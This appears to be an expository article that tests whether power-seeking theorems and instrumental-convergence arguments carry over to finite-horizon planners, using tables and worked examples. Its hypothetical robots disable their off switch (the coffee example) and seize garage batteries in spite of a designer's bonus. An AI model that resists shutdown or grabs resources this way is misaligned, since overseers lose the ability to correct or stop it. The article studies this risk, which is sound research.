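# Power-seeking theorems and planners that minimize one cost over a finite horizon

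## Finite-horizon planners and the question about them

A finite-horizon planner is a control system that uses a model of the world to predict where different sequences of actions would lead. It adds up a cost for the predicted states over a limited number of steps and selects the sequence with the lowest total. Engineers usually call this technique model predictive control. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, lists four-legged robots, quadrotors, miniature racing cars and a robot that cuts food among the machines that have used it. Some AI researchers, of whom Yann LeCun is the best known, want to build far more capable systems that plan in a similar way.

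The power-seeking theorems, which come from a different literature, show that for most goals, an agent acting optimally keeps its options open and avoids shutdown. Researchers disagree about how much these theorems imply for a planner that minimizes one particular cost over a limited number of steps.

### States, actions and costs

A household robot that moves cups from the kitchen table to the dishwasher can illustrate the basic terms. A *state* is a description of the whole situation at one moment, including how many cups are on the table, where the robot is, how much charge its battery has and whether it is on. It must include everything from the past that matters for what happens next. An *action* is something the robot can do in one step, such as driving forward, closing its gripper or waiting. A *transition* is the move from one state to the next. It can involve chance. For example,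 a wet cup might end up in the dishwasher 90% of the time and on the floor 10% of the time. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state.

We need a score to compare policies. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems improve through trial and feedback, the score is a *reward*, a number the agent should make large. Control engineers mostly use a *cost*, a number the controller should keep small. Minimizing a cost is the same as maximizing a reward equal to its negative. In the robot example, the cost of a state is the number of cups on the table. An *optimal policy* is one that no other policy beats on expected total score, whatever the starting state.

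The total depends on how much of the future it includes. One convention is to include every future step but give later ones less weight. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ to the power t, where γ (gamma), the *discount rate*, is a number between 0 and 1. A reward 100 steps away keeps about 0.00003 of its value at γ = 0.9, compared with 0.37 at γ = 0.99. As γ approaches 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the present. The other convention is to add up costs over a fixed number of future steps, called the *planning horizon*, H, and ignore everything after that.

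If the owner presses the robot's off switch, the robot enters a *shutdown state*, which it cannot leave. This is a simplification, because owners do switch robots back on, but it is the standard way to represent shutdown in these models.

### The planner's problem

Write $s_0$ for the present state, $a_0, a_1, \dots$ for the actions under consideration, $f$ for the model that predicts each next state, and $c(s)$ for the cost of a state. The planner solves

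$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \;\; \sum_{t=1}^{H} c(s_t) \;+\; \Phi(s_H), \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t).$$

The sum starts at 1 because no action can change the present state. The last term, $\Phi(s_H)$, is an optional *terminal cost* that represents everything after the plan ends. When outcomes are random, the planner can minimize the expected total instead. Many engineering versions also include a cost for the actions themselves, such as the energy they use.

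A small calculation shows what H does. Suppose there are six cups on the table. The robot can carry them one at a time, one per step, or it can spend two steps fetching a tray and then clear the whole table on the third. The total costs of the two plans are:

| Horizon H | Carry cups one by one | Fetch the tray first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 14 | 12 |

With a horizon of one or two steps, the planner doesn't fetch the tray. At three steps, the plans with and without the tray tie, and at four or more, the planner fetches it. The cost function doesn't include trays. The robot fetches one only because doing so lowers the count of cups later, which makes getting the tray an *instrumental subgoal*, a goal pursued because it helps achieve another goal.

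A good terminal cost can substitute for a longer horizon. Suppose H is still 2 and $\Phi$ is the lowest total cost still to come after the second step. Carrying by hand leaves four cups, which add 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 6, for a total of 15. With the tray in hand, the next step clears the table, so the total stays at 12. The two-step planner now fetches the tray. This depends on $\Phi$ being right, and Lee warns that an arbitrary terminal weight does not correctly represent the long term.

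Most such machines perform only the first action of each plan, then measure the new state and plan again H steps ahead, a cycle known as *replanning*. The later actions in a plan may change in the next round. A replanning machine has a policy in the sense above, because each state leads to a definite first action, even though nobody wrote that rule down. The policy need not be optimal over the long run. With H = 2 and no terminal cost, for example, the robot replans after every cup and still never goes for the tray.

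Recent planners with learned world models vary this scheme. The planner in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) uses a horizon of 5 to 25 steps, depending on the task, and executes the first few actions before planning again. Its model compresses camera images into lists of numbers, and the cost is the squared distance between the list predicted for the final step and the list for an image of the goal. The cost therefore depends only on the final predicted state, $s_H$. *Causal-JEPA* (2026) also scores only the final predicted state. It plans 25 actions, in five blocks of five, and executes all 25 before replanning.

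### Three lengths that are easy to confuse

People who call a system "short-horizon" may mean any of three separate things: that its plans are short, that it runs only briefly, or that its actions have no lasting effects.

The planning horizon is the length of the plan. If the household robot takes a step every half second and H is 20, each plan covers ten seconds, though the robot may run for eight years. Replanning moves the ten-second window forward, but the sum in the formula never includes a cost eleven seconds away, except through a terminal cost. A plan can also cover the robot's whole running time, for example when someone switches it on for only ten minutes. Lee also distinguishes a receding horizon, which keeps its length as time passes, from a shrinking one, which always ends at the same deadline. A robot that must clear the table by eight o'clock could use a shrinking horizon,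 and its plans would get shorter as eight approached.

A short horizon limits which consequences a planner considers when it chooses an action, but the action's effects can outlast both the plan and the machine. A cup that the robot drops in the second step of a ten-second plan stays broken for good. Other effects occur only after the plan ends. A cart in Lee's notes moves at 1 metre per second and can brake at no more than 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 0.25 metres to stop. If it is 0.15 metres from a boundary it must not cross, no command can stop it in time. If its plans cover only a tenth of a second, in which it travels 0.1 metres at its present speed, the planner predicts no violation even though one is already unavoidable. For this reason Lee advises a horizon long enough to capture the important consequences of the first action.

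### Why anyone asked

The worry behind the theorems predates them. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These included self-protection and acquiring resources. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) developed the idea into the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which says that some subgoals would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His main example is staying in operation. An agent with a goal that "extends some way into the future" can usually do more for that goal if it continues to exist, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own survival. The thesis concerns what is useful to an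 agent. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge, and he noted that people have no such urge to file tax returns even though doing so is useful for many of their goals.

In Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and LeCun argued that the worry rests on a confusion. People conflate intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in primate evolution. In their view, intelligence is a means and does not provide the goal. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they did not need to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

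This does not answer Bostrom, who had already granted that an artificial agent may place no final value on surviving. His argument requires only that the agent has a goal and could still act on it in the future. A better objection is that the phrase "some way into the future" does not specify how far, which could decide whether his argument applies to a machine that adds up costs over 25 steps.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) presented its theorems as a way to clarify this dispute. It cited Omohundro and Bostrom among those who expect intelligent agents to seek power, and LeCun and Zador among those who suspect that such fears come from treating machines like people. The paper argued that the tendency follows from symmetries in many environments, without assuming human-like instincts. It proved this for optimal policies and left the policies that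 real systems learn to future work.

LeCun's side of the dispute is unusual because he also proposes a design, and it is an explicit optimizer. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes a system that searches for the action sequence with the lowest estimated future cost and outputs the first action, as in classical optimal control. AMI Labs, the company he has since started, describes systems that plan their actions with a world model, within safety guardrails. LeCun still doubts the danger. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he blames the recent incidents with rogue AI agents on poor oversight and badly built sandboxes, and that he says the agents did exactly what people had asked of them. A reader of Bostrom could accept that last remark and draw the opposite conclusion, since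 instrumental convergence is a claim about systems that do pursue the goals people give them.

So the doubter proposes to build roughly the kind of machine the theorems describe, an agent that picks actions by how well they score. But the machine differs, or may differ, from the theorems' agent in four ways.

Such a planner minimizes one fixed cost, while the theorems cover many possible reward functions. A result that holds for most of those functions may not hold for the one a designer chose. The cost function is also separate from the rest of the planner. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) names this as an advantage of planning, since the same world model can serve different reward functions without adaptation. A designer can therefore change the goal without changing the rest.

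The planner has a finite horizon, whereas Turner and colleagues' agents sum rewards over an infinite one. One of their main results concerns agents that maximize average reward, for which only long-run rewards matter. When γ = 0, their agents consider only the next state's reward, as a planner with H = 1 does. Most real planners have horizons between these extremes.

A planner picks the best plan it finds, so unlike an optimal policy, it can miss better ones. Even with only four possible actions per step, there are about 10^15 different 25-step plans. The planner in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* works with 50 candidate sequences at a time and refines them over 30 rounds. The world model also makes errors, and an optimizer may favor actions that score well only because the model is wrong about them.

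Finally, the cost function must assign a cost to shutdown. If it keeps counting cups after someone switches the robot off, then being off beside a table with six cups adds six per step to the total for the rest of the plan, and staying on to keep tidying has a lower total cost. If the designer instead assigns the shutdown state a cost of zero, no state has a lower cost, and the plan with the lowest total may be the one that reaches the off switch soonest.

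## What the power-seeking theorems assume and prove

Turner and colleagues took a set of rewards, considered every way of assigning those rewards to the states of an environment, and compared how many assignments favor staying on with how many favor shutting down. They made no assumption about how a designer would score the shutdown state. Their environments have finitely many states and actions, and the agent always knows which state it is in. The layout of the environment, especially which states the agent can leave, determines which count is larger.

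### Listing an agent's options

Their running example has eight states. From the start state, the agent can go up, left or right, and it can never come back. Going up leads to a shutdown state, Off. Going left leads through an entry state to states L1 and L2. The agent can stay in L1 indefinitely, but from L2 it must return to L1. Going right leads through another entry state to R1 and R2, and the agent can stay in either.

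A policy's total reward depends on how much time the agent spends in each state, with later time counting for less. The *visit distribution* of a policy π from a state s records this as a list with one number per state:

$$\mathbf f^{\pi,s}(\gamma)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb E\left[\mathbf e_{s_t}\right]$$

Here $\mathbf e_{s_t}$ is a list with a 1 for the agent's state at step t and a 0 for every other state, and $\mathbb E$ is the expected value. At γ = 0.5, the numbers in the resulting list always add up to 2. An agent that starts in L1 and stays there has a 2 for L1. If it alternates between L1 and L2, it has 4/3 for L1 and 2/3 for L2. Multiplying each number by its state's reward and adding the results gives the policy's total discounted reward.

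The set of lists available from a state therefore describes everything the agent can do from there, regardless of the reward function. There is one possible list from Off, two from L1, and three from R1. One of the three from R1 alternates between R1 and R2, which can't be strictly better than staying in whichever state has the higher reward. Options like this are called *dominated*, and the theorems can ignore them.

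### POWER

Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure it, they imagine drawing the agent's reward function at random and ask how well the agent could do on average:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the distribution over reward functions, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest expected total reward the agent can get from s under the reward function R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't control its current state. The weights on the remaining steps, γ + γ² + γ³ + ..., add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the fraction in front turns the total into a weighted average per step.

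Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. In Off, the agent receives the same reward forever, and that reward averages 1/2, so the POWER of Off is 1/2. From R1, the agent can settle in the better of R1 and R2. The larger of two such numbers averages 2/3, so the POWER of R1 is 2/3. From L1, the agent can spend the next step in the better of L1 and L2, where the reward averages 2/3. On the step after that, it is in L1 whichever it chose, and the reward averages 1/2. These two steps repeat, which gives the formula in the table.

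| State | What the agent can do | POWER | At γ near 0 | At γ = 0.5 | At γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Stay | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| L1 | Stay, or alternate with L2 | (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ) | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| R1 | Stay in R1 or settle in R2 | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

An agent that cares only about the next step has as much POWER in L1 as in R1. As the agent becomes more patient, its POWER in R1 becomes greater than its POWER in L1.

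These figures depend on how we draw the reward functions. If $\mathcal D$ always draws the function that is 1 in Off and 0 everywhere else, Off has the highest possible POWER. A skeptic could fairly object that any ranking of states by POWER reflects someone's choice of distribution.

### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

Turner and colleagues used permutations to answer this objection. A permutation reassigns a reward function's rewards among the states. The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that permutations can produce from it.

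One permutation swaps the rewards of L1 and R1 and also those of L2 and R2. If the original reward function makes L1 strictly more valuable than R1, the swapped one makes R1 strictly more valuable, because the agent can now do on the right whatever it did on the left and collect the same rewards. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so each function that favors L1 has its own partner that favors R1. The orbit therefore contains at least as many functions that favor R1 as functions that favor L1. The argument doesn't work in reverse, because an agent on the right may prefer to stay in R2 forever, and an agent on the left has no corresponding option.

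In the theorems, to say that a quantity is larger "for most" reward functions means only that, in every orbit, at least as many versions of the reward function make it larger as make it smaller, not counting ties.

Such a majority can be small. For example, the 28 reward functions that give 1 in exactly two of the eight states and 0 in the other six form a single orbit. For a single reward function, POWER is the best weighted average reward the agent can get after the present step. R1 has more POWER than L1 under 11 of the 28 functions, L1 has more under 9, and they tie under 8. The margin comes from the two functions that reward L2 and one of the right-hand states. Under those two, an agent on the right collects 1 on every step, while an agent on the left collects it on every other step. The counts are the same at every γ above 0, but at γ = 0 R1 and L1 each have more POWER under 9 functions.

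So R1 wins "for most" of these reward functions even though only 39% of them are in its favor. The paper's lemma guarantees only that R1 does at least as well as L1 in at least half of each orbit. The count also weights every version equally, although designers are more likely to write some reward functions than others.

### The result that holds at every discount rate

Turner and colleagues proved two families of results about what an agent will do, and summaries often conflate them. Proposition 6.9 belongs to the family that holds for every discount factor γ from 0 to 1. It compares two actions in the same state. Suppose the visit distributions available after one action contain a relabeled copy of those available after the other. Then, given some conditions on which states the agent can reach by other routes, the action with more options leads to at least as much POWER for most reward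 functions and is optimal at least as often. If that action also offers an undominated option with no counterpart after the other action, the opposite comparison fails for every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

In the running example, the options available after going right include a copy of those available after going left, so going right is optimal for more reward functions. The results also suggest that a robot crossing a room will tend not to break a vase immediately, since that would leave it with strictly fewer options.

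The discount rate doesn't matter here because the copy matches the original step by step, so γ gives each step the same weight in both. The paper describes the symmetries this requires as hard to satisfy. Even in its own example, the proposition cannot be used to compare going right with shutting down. Going up puts the agent in Off after one step and keeps it there, but going right puts it in an entry state where it cannot stay, so no relabeling reproduces "one step, then the same state forever." If the agent could wait in the entry state, waiting there would be a copy of being off, and the proposition would apply.

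At γ = 0, the guarantee can reduce to a tie. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), proves that when actions have deterministic outcomes and rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, every action available in a state is equally likely to be optimal. The agent considers only the next state's reward, so the number of options available from that state doesn't affect its choice.

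### The shutdown result and the patient limit

The conclusion about shutdown comes from Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14, which concern a different kind of agent. An *average-optimal* policy maximizes reward per step over an unlimited future. The agent's score depends only on the share of time it eventually spends in each state, so anything that happens only a finite number of times has no effect. From the example's start state, the agent can end up permanently in Off, L1, R1 or R2, or alternate within either pair.

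This makes copies much easier to find, because entry states, corridors and detours no longer count. Two regions can match even if one is a thousand steps farther away. Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of these long-run patterns. If the larger set contains a relabeled copy of the smaller, and the two sets share no states with the other undominated patterns, then for most reward functions average-optimal policies end up in the larger set at least as often as in the smaller one.

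Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state in which the agent can remain. If there are others like it, average-optimal agents tend not to end up in that one. This is a weak claim for an ordinary state, since a robot may cross the center of a room many times without settling there. The claim is stronger for shutdown because the agent cannot leave that state, so an agent that ends up anywhere else must never have entered it.

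Turner and colleagues illustrated the point with Pac-Man, keeping the game's movement rules but not its usual score. In one position, moving left runs the player into a ghost and ends the game, while other moves keep thousands of long-run patterns available. For most reward functions over the game's states, average-optimal policies do not go left.

The paper proves that POWER changes continuously with the discount rate γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER in the limit as γ approaches 1 also does so when the agent is patient enough, meaning that γ is close enough to 1. The paper leaves the corresponding step for optimality, which concerns what the agent actually does, to future work.

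For continuous distributions of reward functions, Turner's dissertation proves that the probability that a given option is optimal changes continuously with the discount factor γ. It also proves that if one option is strictly more likely than another to be optimal in the limit as γ approaches 1, it remains so for γ slightly below 1. Neither result specifies how close to 1 γ must be, and the answer also depends on the reward function. Suppose a state one step away gives a reward of 0.995 per step forever, and another, two steps away, gives 1. An agent with γ = 0.99 goes to the nearer state, while an average-optimal agent goes to the farther one. A similar reward function exists for every γ below 1.

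Differences in POWER between states also disappear in the limit if the agent can move between those states in both directions. Turner showed that all states have the same POWER at γ = 1 in an environment where the agent can get from any state to any other. If the agent can move with certainty between two states in one step, in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, Turner and colleagues proved that the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 at γ = 0.99. Shutdown still reduces POWER in the limit in these models because it is permanent. If the owner could switch the robot back on, and the robot could then reach every other state, being off would not reduce its POWER in the limit.

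### When more POWER is a detour

Optimal policies do not necessarily seek POWER. In the paper's counterexample, an agent can go north, to a state from which it can reach any of three final states, or northeast, to a state from which it can reach only two of them, but without a detour. With independent uniform rewards, the northern state has a POWER of 3/4 and the northeastern one 2/3. Yet going northeast is optimal with probability 2/3, because the best of the three final states has a 2/3 chance of being one of the two it leads to.

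No refinement of the definition will remove every such case. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) proves that neither power nor any other convergent instrumental goal can rank all the options an agent might face.

Thorstad (2026) notes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that most later power-seeking theorems build on this model. He argues that warnings of catastrophe need the much stronger conclusion that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which goes far beyond preferring R1 to Off. Turner and colleagues themselves cautioned that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

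### Decision-makers that are not optimal

An optimal agent's POWER can include options that a planner with a limited search would never find. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues described a state with three possible successors, two of which the agent can reach only by picking one exact action out of an astronomically large number. An optimal agent has more POWER in this state than in a neighbor with two easily reached successors, but an agent that has to discover its options by trial and error is better off in the neighbor. They therefore also defined a version of POWER based on the policies an agent can actually produce.

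Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, removed the assumption of optimality altogether. They began with a reduced version of Pac-Man that has only three outcomes. The player can die to the ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six possible orders, which form one orbit. The table compares four ways of choosing among the outcomes:

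| Utility of ghost, cherry, apple | Picks the highest | Picks the lowest | Chance of survival, exponential weights | Chance of survival, "good enough" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | Ghost | Apple | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 10, 0, 5 | Ghost | Cherry | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 5, 10, 0 | Cherry | Apple | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 5, 0, 10 | Apple | Cherry | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 0, 10, 5 | Cherry | Ghost | 1.000 | 1 |
| 0, 5, 10 | Apple | Ghost | 1.000 | 1 |

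A *Boltzmann-rational* agent picks each outcome with a probability proportional to the exponential of that outcome's utility. A *satisficer* picks at random among outcomes with a utility of at least 3. An agent that maximizes utility survives in four of the six cases, and one that minimizes utility survives in a different four. The Boltzmann-rational agent will probably survive in four. The satisficer is more likely to live than die in two cases and is never more likely to die.

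The agents survive so often because two of the three possible outcomes involve survival, and this doesn't require them to be good at achieving their goals.

### Retargetability and the n-to-1 ratio

Turner and Tadepalli turned this pattern into a general condition. Let θ be a decision procedure's goal, and let p(A | θ) be the probability that the procedure brings about an outcome in the set A. In the Pac-Man example, A contains only the ghost, and B contains the cherry and the apple. The procedure is *retargetable* from A to B if some permutation turns every goal that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A. Swapping the utilities of the ghost and the cherry does this for an agent that maximizes utility.

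Often there are several such permutations. A procedure is n-fold retargetable if n permutations satisfy three conditions:

- Each of them turns any goal that favors A into one that favors B.
- The new goals all belong to the set of goals under consideration.
- No two of the new goals coincide, even when they come from different starting goals.

The theorem then follows by counting. Every goal that favors A produces n separate goals that favor B, so in each orbit

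$$\#\{\theta : p(B\mid\theta)>p(A\mid\theta)\}\;\ge\; n\cdot\#\{\theta : p(A\mid\theta)>p(B\mid\theta)\}$$

For the agent that picks the highest utility, n = 2 because there are two swaps, the ghost with the cherry and the ghost with the apple. Each swap turns the two goals that lead to death into two of the four that lead to survival, and together the swaps produce all four.

This made the earlier results more precise. In the eight-state example, the agent can stay in three states other than Off. Turner and colleagues had shown that avoiding Off is average-optimal for at least half of each orbit, and Turner and Tadepalli raised this to at least three quarters. In real Pac-Man, with its vast number of states, they suggested that immediate death might be average-optimal for only one reward function in a million.

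The theorem does not involve optimality, discounting or a horizon. The difficulty in applying it is showing that a procedure is retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli proved this for every procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, provided that B contains n copies of A and that the permutations leave the overall set of options unchanged. Their result covers the four procedures in the table and also an agent that draws k options at random and takes the best. That agent only loosely resembles a planner that samples candidate plans, because the planner samples sequences of actions, and most random sequences may lead to the same few outcomes.

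The theorem can cover a restricted set of goals, such as those a designer might plausibly specify, but only if the set still contains the permuted versions of those goals.

### A goal with a deadline

Turner and Tadepalli tested the idea on a larger example, the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects items such as keys and swords. They reasoned about what various decision procedures would do, without training any agents.

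The opening move has five possible actions. Suppose the goal assigns a reward directly to each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest reward. This procedure is fourfold retargetable from "down" to the other four actions, so at least four times as many goals favor one of those four as favor "down". If every action except "down" is fatal, the agent dies under most goals defined over actions, but goes down and survives under most goals defined over later outcomes. A tendency to survive therefore requires goals that place value on the outcomes of actions.

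The next example is an agent that cares only about what is on the screen at step 1,000. A goal assigns a reward to every possible screen, and the agent follows a policy that leads to the best screen it can reach by then. Because the screen shows the score, the inventory and the current room, the agent can reach far more screens only by leaving the first room than it can reach without leaving. If n is the first number divided by the second, rounded down, then at least n times as many goals lead the agent to leave as to stay.

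The agent here already plans over a finite horizon, H = 1,000, with a cost only on the last step. The *Causal-JEPA* planner has the same form with a horizon of 25. But the argument needs a horizon long enough for the agent to leave the room and do different things outside it.

Few designers would assign an arbitrary reward to every possible screen, so Turner and Tadepalli also tried a simpler family of goals. Each goal assigns rewards to four items (a key, a sword, a torch and an amulet), and the agent wants the most valuable inventory at step 1,000. In the first room it can get only a key. Swapping the key's value with that of any other item gives the agent a reason to leave, so when the values are positive, goals that favor leaving outnumber those that favor staying by at least 3 to 1. This tendency to leave is far weaker than the number of screens would suggest. The ratio depends on how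 much freedom the family of goals allows, as well as on the layout of the temple.

### Procedures that cannot be retargeted

The theorem doesn't apply to procedures that are not retargetable. The simplest example is an agent that always moves down, so changing its goal doesn't change what it does.

DQN, an influential learning algorithm for Atari games from 2015, fails because it apparently never receives a reward for any item. Turner and Tadepalli inferred from its published score of zero on Montezuma's Revenge that it never picks up the first key. Changing what the items are worth therefore doesn't affect its training or the behavior it learns. Go-Explore, a later algorithm built to explore such games, can reach distant items, and Turner and Tadepalli expect that changing the rewards would change where it goes.

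From this they speculated that more capable algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and extended the point to planning algorithms that reliably find high-scoring outcomes. On this view, a weak system may not seek power only because it can't find the plans that would serve its goal. A planner whose cost function can be swapped is retargetable only as far as its search and world model allow.

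The results therefore rest on different combinations of assumptions:

| Result | Must the agent be optimal? | Discount rate or horizon | Symmetry of the environment | Must the goals be closed under permutation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that keep options open, Proposition 6.9 (Turner and colleagues) | Yes | Any γ from 0 to 1 | One action's options contain a copy of the other's, matched step by step | Yes, the count covers whole orbits |
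| Avoiding shutdown, Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14 (Turner and colleagues) | Yes | Average reward only | A copy among long-run patterns, such as another state in which the agent can stay | Yes, the count covers whole orbits |
| POWER near the limit (Turner and colleagues) | Yes | γ close enough to 1 | None beyond what makes the difference strict at γ = 1 | No, it holds for each distribution with a strict difference |
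| Probability of being optimal near the limit (Turner) | Yes | γ close enough to 1 | None beyond what makes the difference strict at γ = 1 | No, but the distribution must be continuous |
| The n-to-1 ratio (Turner and Tadepalli) | No | None specified | None directly, but the procedure must be n-fold retargetable | In part, since the set must contain the n permuted versions |
| Choices based on expected utility (Turner and Tadepalli) | No | None specified | The larger set of outcomes contains n copies of the smaller | Yes, the count covers whole orbits |
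| Leaving the first room (Turner and Tadepalli) | Yes, for the agent that seeks the best final screen | Step 1,000 | More final screens require leaving than do not | Yes, over all screens or over the four item values |

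## The case that the conclusion carries over to finite-horizon planners

A planner has one cost function, which its designer knows. Researchers who expect the planner to avoid shutdown therefore don't have to count how many possible goals would lead it to do so. They can start from the planner's one goal and ask what would interfere with it.

### Fetching the coffee

The best-known argument of this kind comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. In workshop slides, Russell (2017) wrote that a robot with an objective has an incentive to disable its own off switch, because "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In later slides, Russell reasons that the robot must fetch the coffee and can't do so if it is dead, so it must disable the switch.

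The argument requires no distribution over goals. It also seems to require only a short future, since fetching coffee takes a few minutes.

A small calculation shows how this works for a finite-horizon planner. Suppose the coffee takes five steps to deliver, each step carries a 10% chance that someone switches the robot off, and disabling the switch takes one step. A state costs 1 until the coffee arrives and 0 from then on. If the robot is off and the coffee never came, the cost stays at 1. Going straight for the coffee succeeds with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59. Disabling the switch first succeeds with probability 0.9, but the coffee arrives a step later. The expected total costs are:

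| Horizon H | Go straight for the coffee | Disable the switch first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.41 | 5.00 |
| 6 | 4.82 | 5.10 |
| 7 | 5.23 | 5.20 |
| 10 | 6.46 | 5.50 |

The planner leaves the switch alone at H = 5 or 6 and disables it at 7 or more. Disabling the switch delays the coffee, so the planner does it only if the horizon is at least slightly longer than the errand. If only the final state has a cost, as in the *Causal-JEPA* planner, the delay doesn't matter as long as the coffee arrives in time. Disabling the switch is then better at H = 6 too, with an expected cost of 0.10 instead of 0.41.

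Thorstad objects to a step in arguments for instrumental convergence, the inference that an agent will pursue something because it would help achieve one of the agent's goals. Agents usually have several goals. Money would be useful to him, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Someone defending Russell's argument could reply that a planner takes such values into account only if its designer puts them into the cost function. If disabling the switch gives the lowest predicted total cost, the planner selects that plan.

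### A theorem about a single fixed goal

Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved results of this kind in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), several years before Turner and colleagues. Their theorems are about taking resources and apply to shutdown only indirectly. But their agent is much closer to a finite-horizon planner, because it has one fixed utility function that depends only on the final state, and it chooses a finite sequence of actions.

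The model divides the universe into regions. At each step, the agent chooses an action in every region, and a region's next state depends only on its current state and the action there. The agent also has a pool of resources to divide among the regions, and its allocation to a region determines which actions it can take there. Resources can include energy, matter, machines and techniques. After each step, the pool contains whatever the agent didn't allocate plus whatever it gets back from the regions. The HALT action is always available and needs no resources, and every sequence of actions must end with HALT in all regions.

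The agent's utility is a sum with one term for each region:

$$U(s)=\sum_i U_i(s_i)$$

Here, s is the final state of the universe and $s_i$ is the final state of region i. The agent picks the feasible sequence with the highest U. A planner whose only cost is a terminal cost Φ solves a problem of the same form, with U = −Φ and at most H steps.

In the theorems, an agent is *indifferent* to a region if the region's state doesn't affect the agent's utility. A *null action* produces no new resources. A *cheap lunch* is a series of actions in one region that each give back at least the resources they used, where at least one action also produces new resources. A cheap lunch is *compatible* with a plan for the other regions if it uses only resources that the plan leaves free.

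Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate a cheap lunch with solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. Their formal definition is narrower because it requires every action to return what it used, so a panel that returns less energy than it uses in even one step doesn't qualify.

Lemma 1 shows that a compatible cheap lunch never lowers the agent's utility. If a plan has only null actions in a region to which the agent is indifferent, replacing them with a compatible cheap lunch leaves the agent with at least as many resources at every step. The agent can therefore still do everything it did in other regions, and its final utility is the same.

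Theorem 1 follows directly. If an optimal plan has a compatible cheap lunch in such a region, some optimal plan takes resources from the region, though an equally good plan may take nothing.

Theorem 2 gives a condition that rules this out. Let u be the highest utility the agent can get from the other regions without resources from region i. If a cheap lunch in region i would supply what the agent needs for a plan worth more than u, then every optimal plan takes resources from region i.

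Theorem 3 covers an agent that cares somewhat about region i. Let Δuᵢ be the largest difference the region's state can make to the agent's utility. Every optimal plan still takes resources from the region if those resources allow a plan worth more than u + Δuᵢ elsewhere.

### An example with two regions

Suppose a robot's utility is the number of clean cups in the kitchen when it halts. There are six dirty cups, and washing one takes a step and uses up a battery. The robot has two batteries and can collect four more from the garage, one per step. Since the model lets the agent act in every region at once, the robot can wash a cup and collect a battery in the same step.

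In the first two columns of results, the robot's utility does not depend on the garage. In the last column, the designer has added a bonus of 3 to its utility function, which the robot receives if all four batteries are still in the garage at the end.

| Steps before HALT | Takes batteries | Leaves them | Leaves them, with the bonus of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
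| 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 5 |

With two steps, the robot gains nothing from more batteries, so only Theorem 1 applies. From three steps on, Theorem 2 applies, and every optimal plan takes batteries from the garage. With the bonus, the robot leaves those batteries alone for up to four steps, and at five, taking them and leaving them are tied. At six, washing all the cups is worth more than 2 + 3, so the robot takes the batteries, as Theorem 3 predicts. So a safeguard strong enough for a four-step planner can be too weak for a six-step one.

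### How much the theorem assumes

The example makes the garage unusually attractive because the robot can take batteries without losing any time. A real robot can't be in two places at once. If it had to choose between washing and collecting in each step, a third battery would be useful only with a horizon of at least four. If the trip to the garage took five steps each way, the horizon would have to be at least 14. Benson-Tilsen and Soares can represent travel by requiring the agent to acquire certain resources before its actions affect a distant region, but then that region may contain no cheap lunch that the agent can finish in time.

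In its announcement *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares was executive director, states informally that for the result to hold, resources must be useful enough to outweigh the cost of extracting them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think that Earth easily meets this condition. They cite an estimate that a square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight per day, and that plants and other biomass hold another 10⁸ joules per square metre on average. But in a ten-second plan, a square metre would provide only about 1,200 joules of sunlight.

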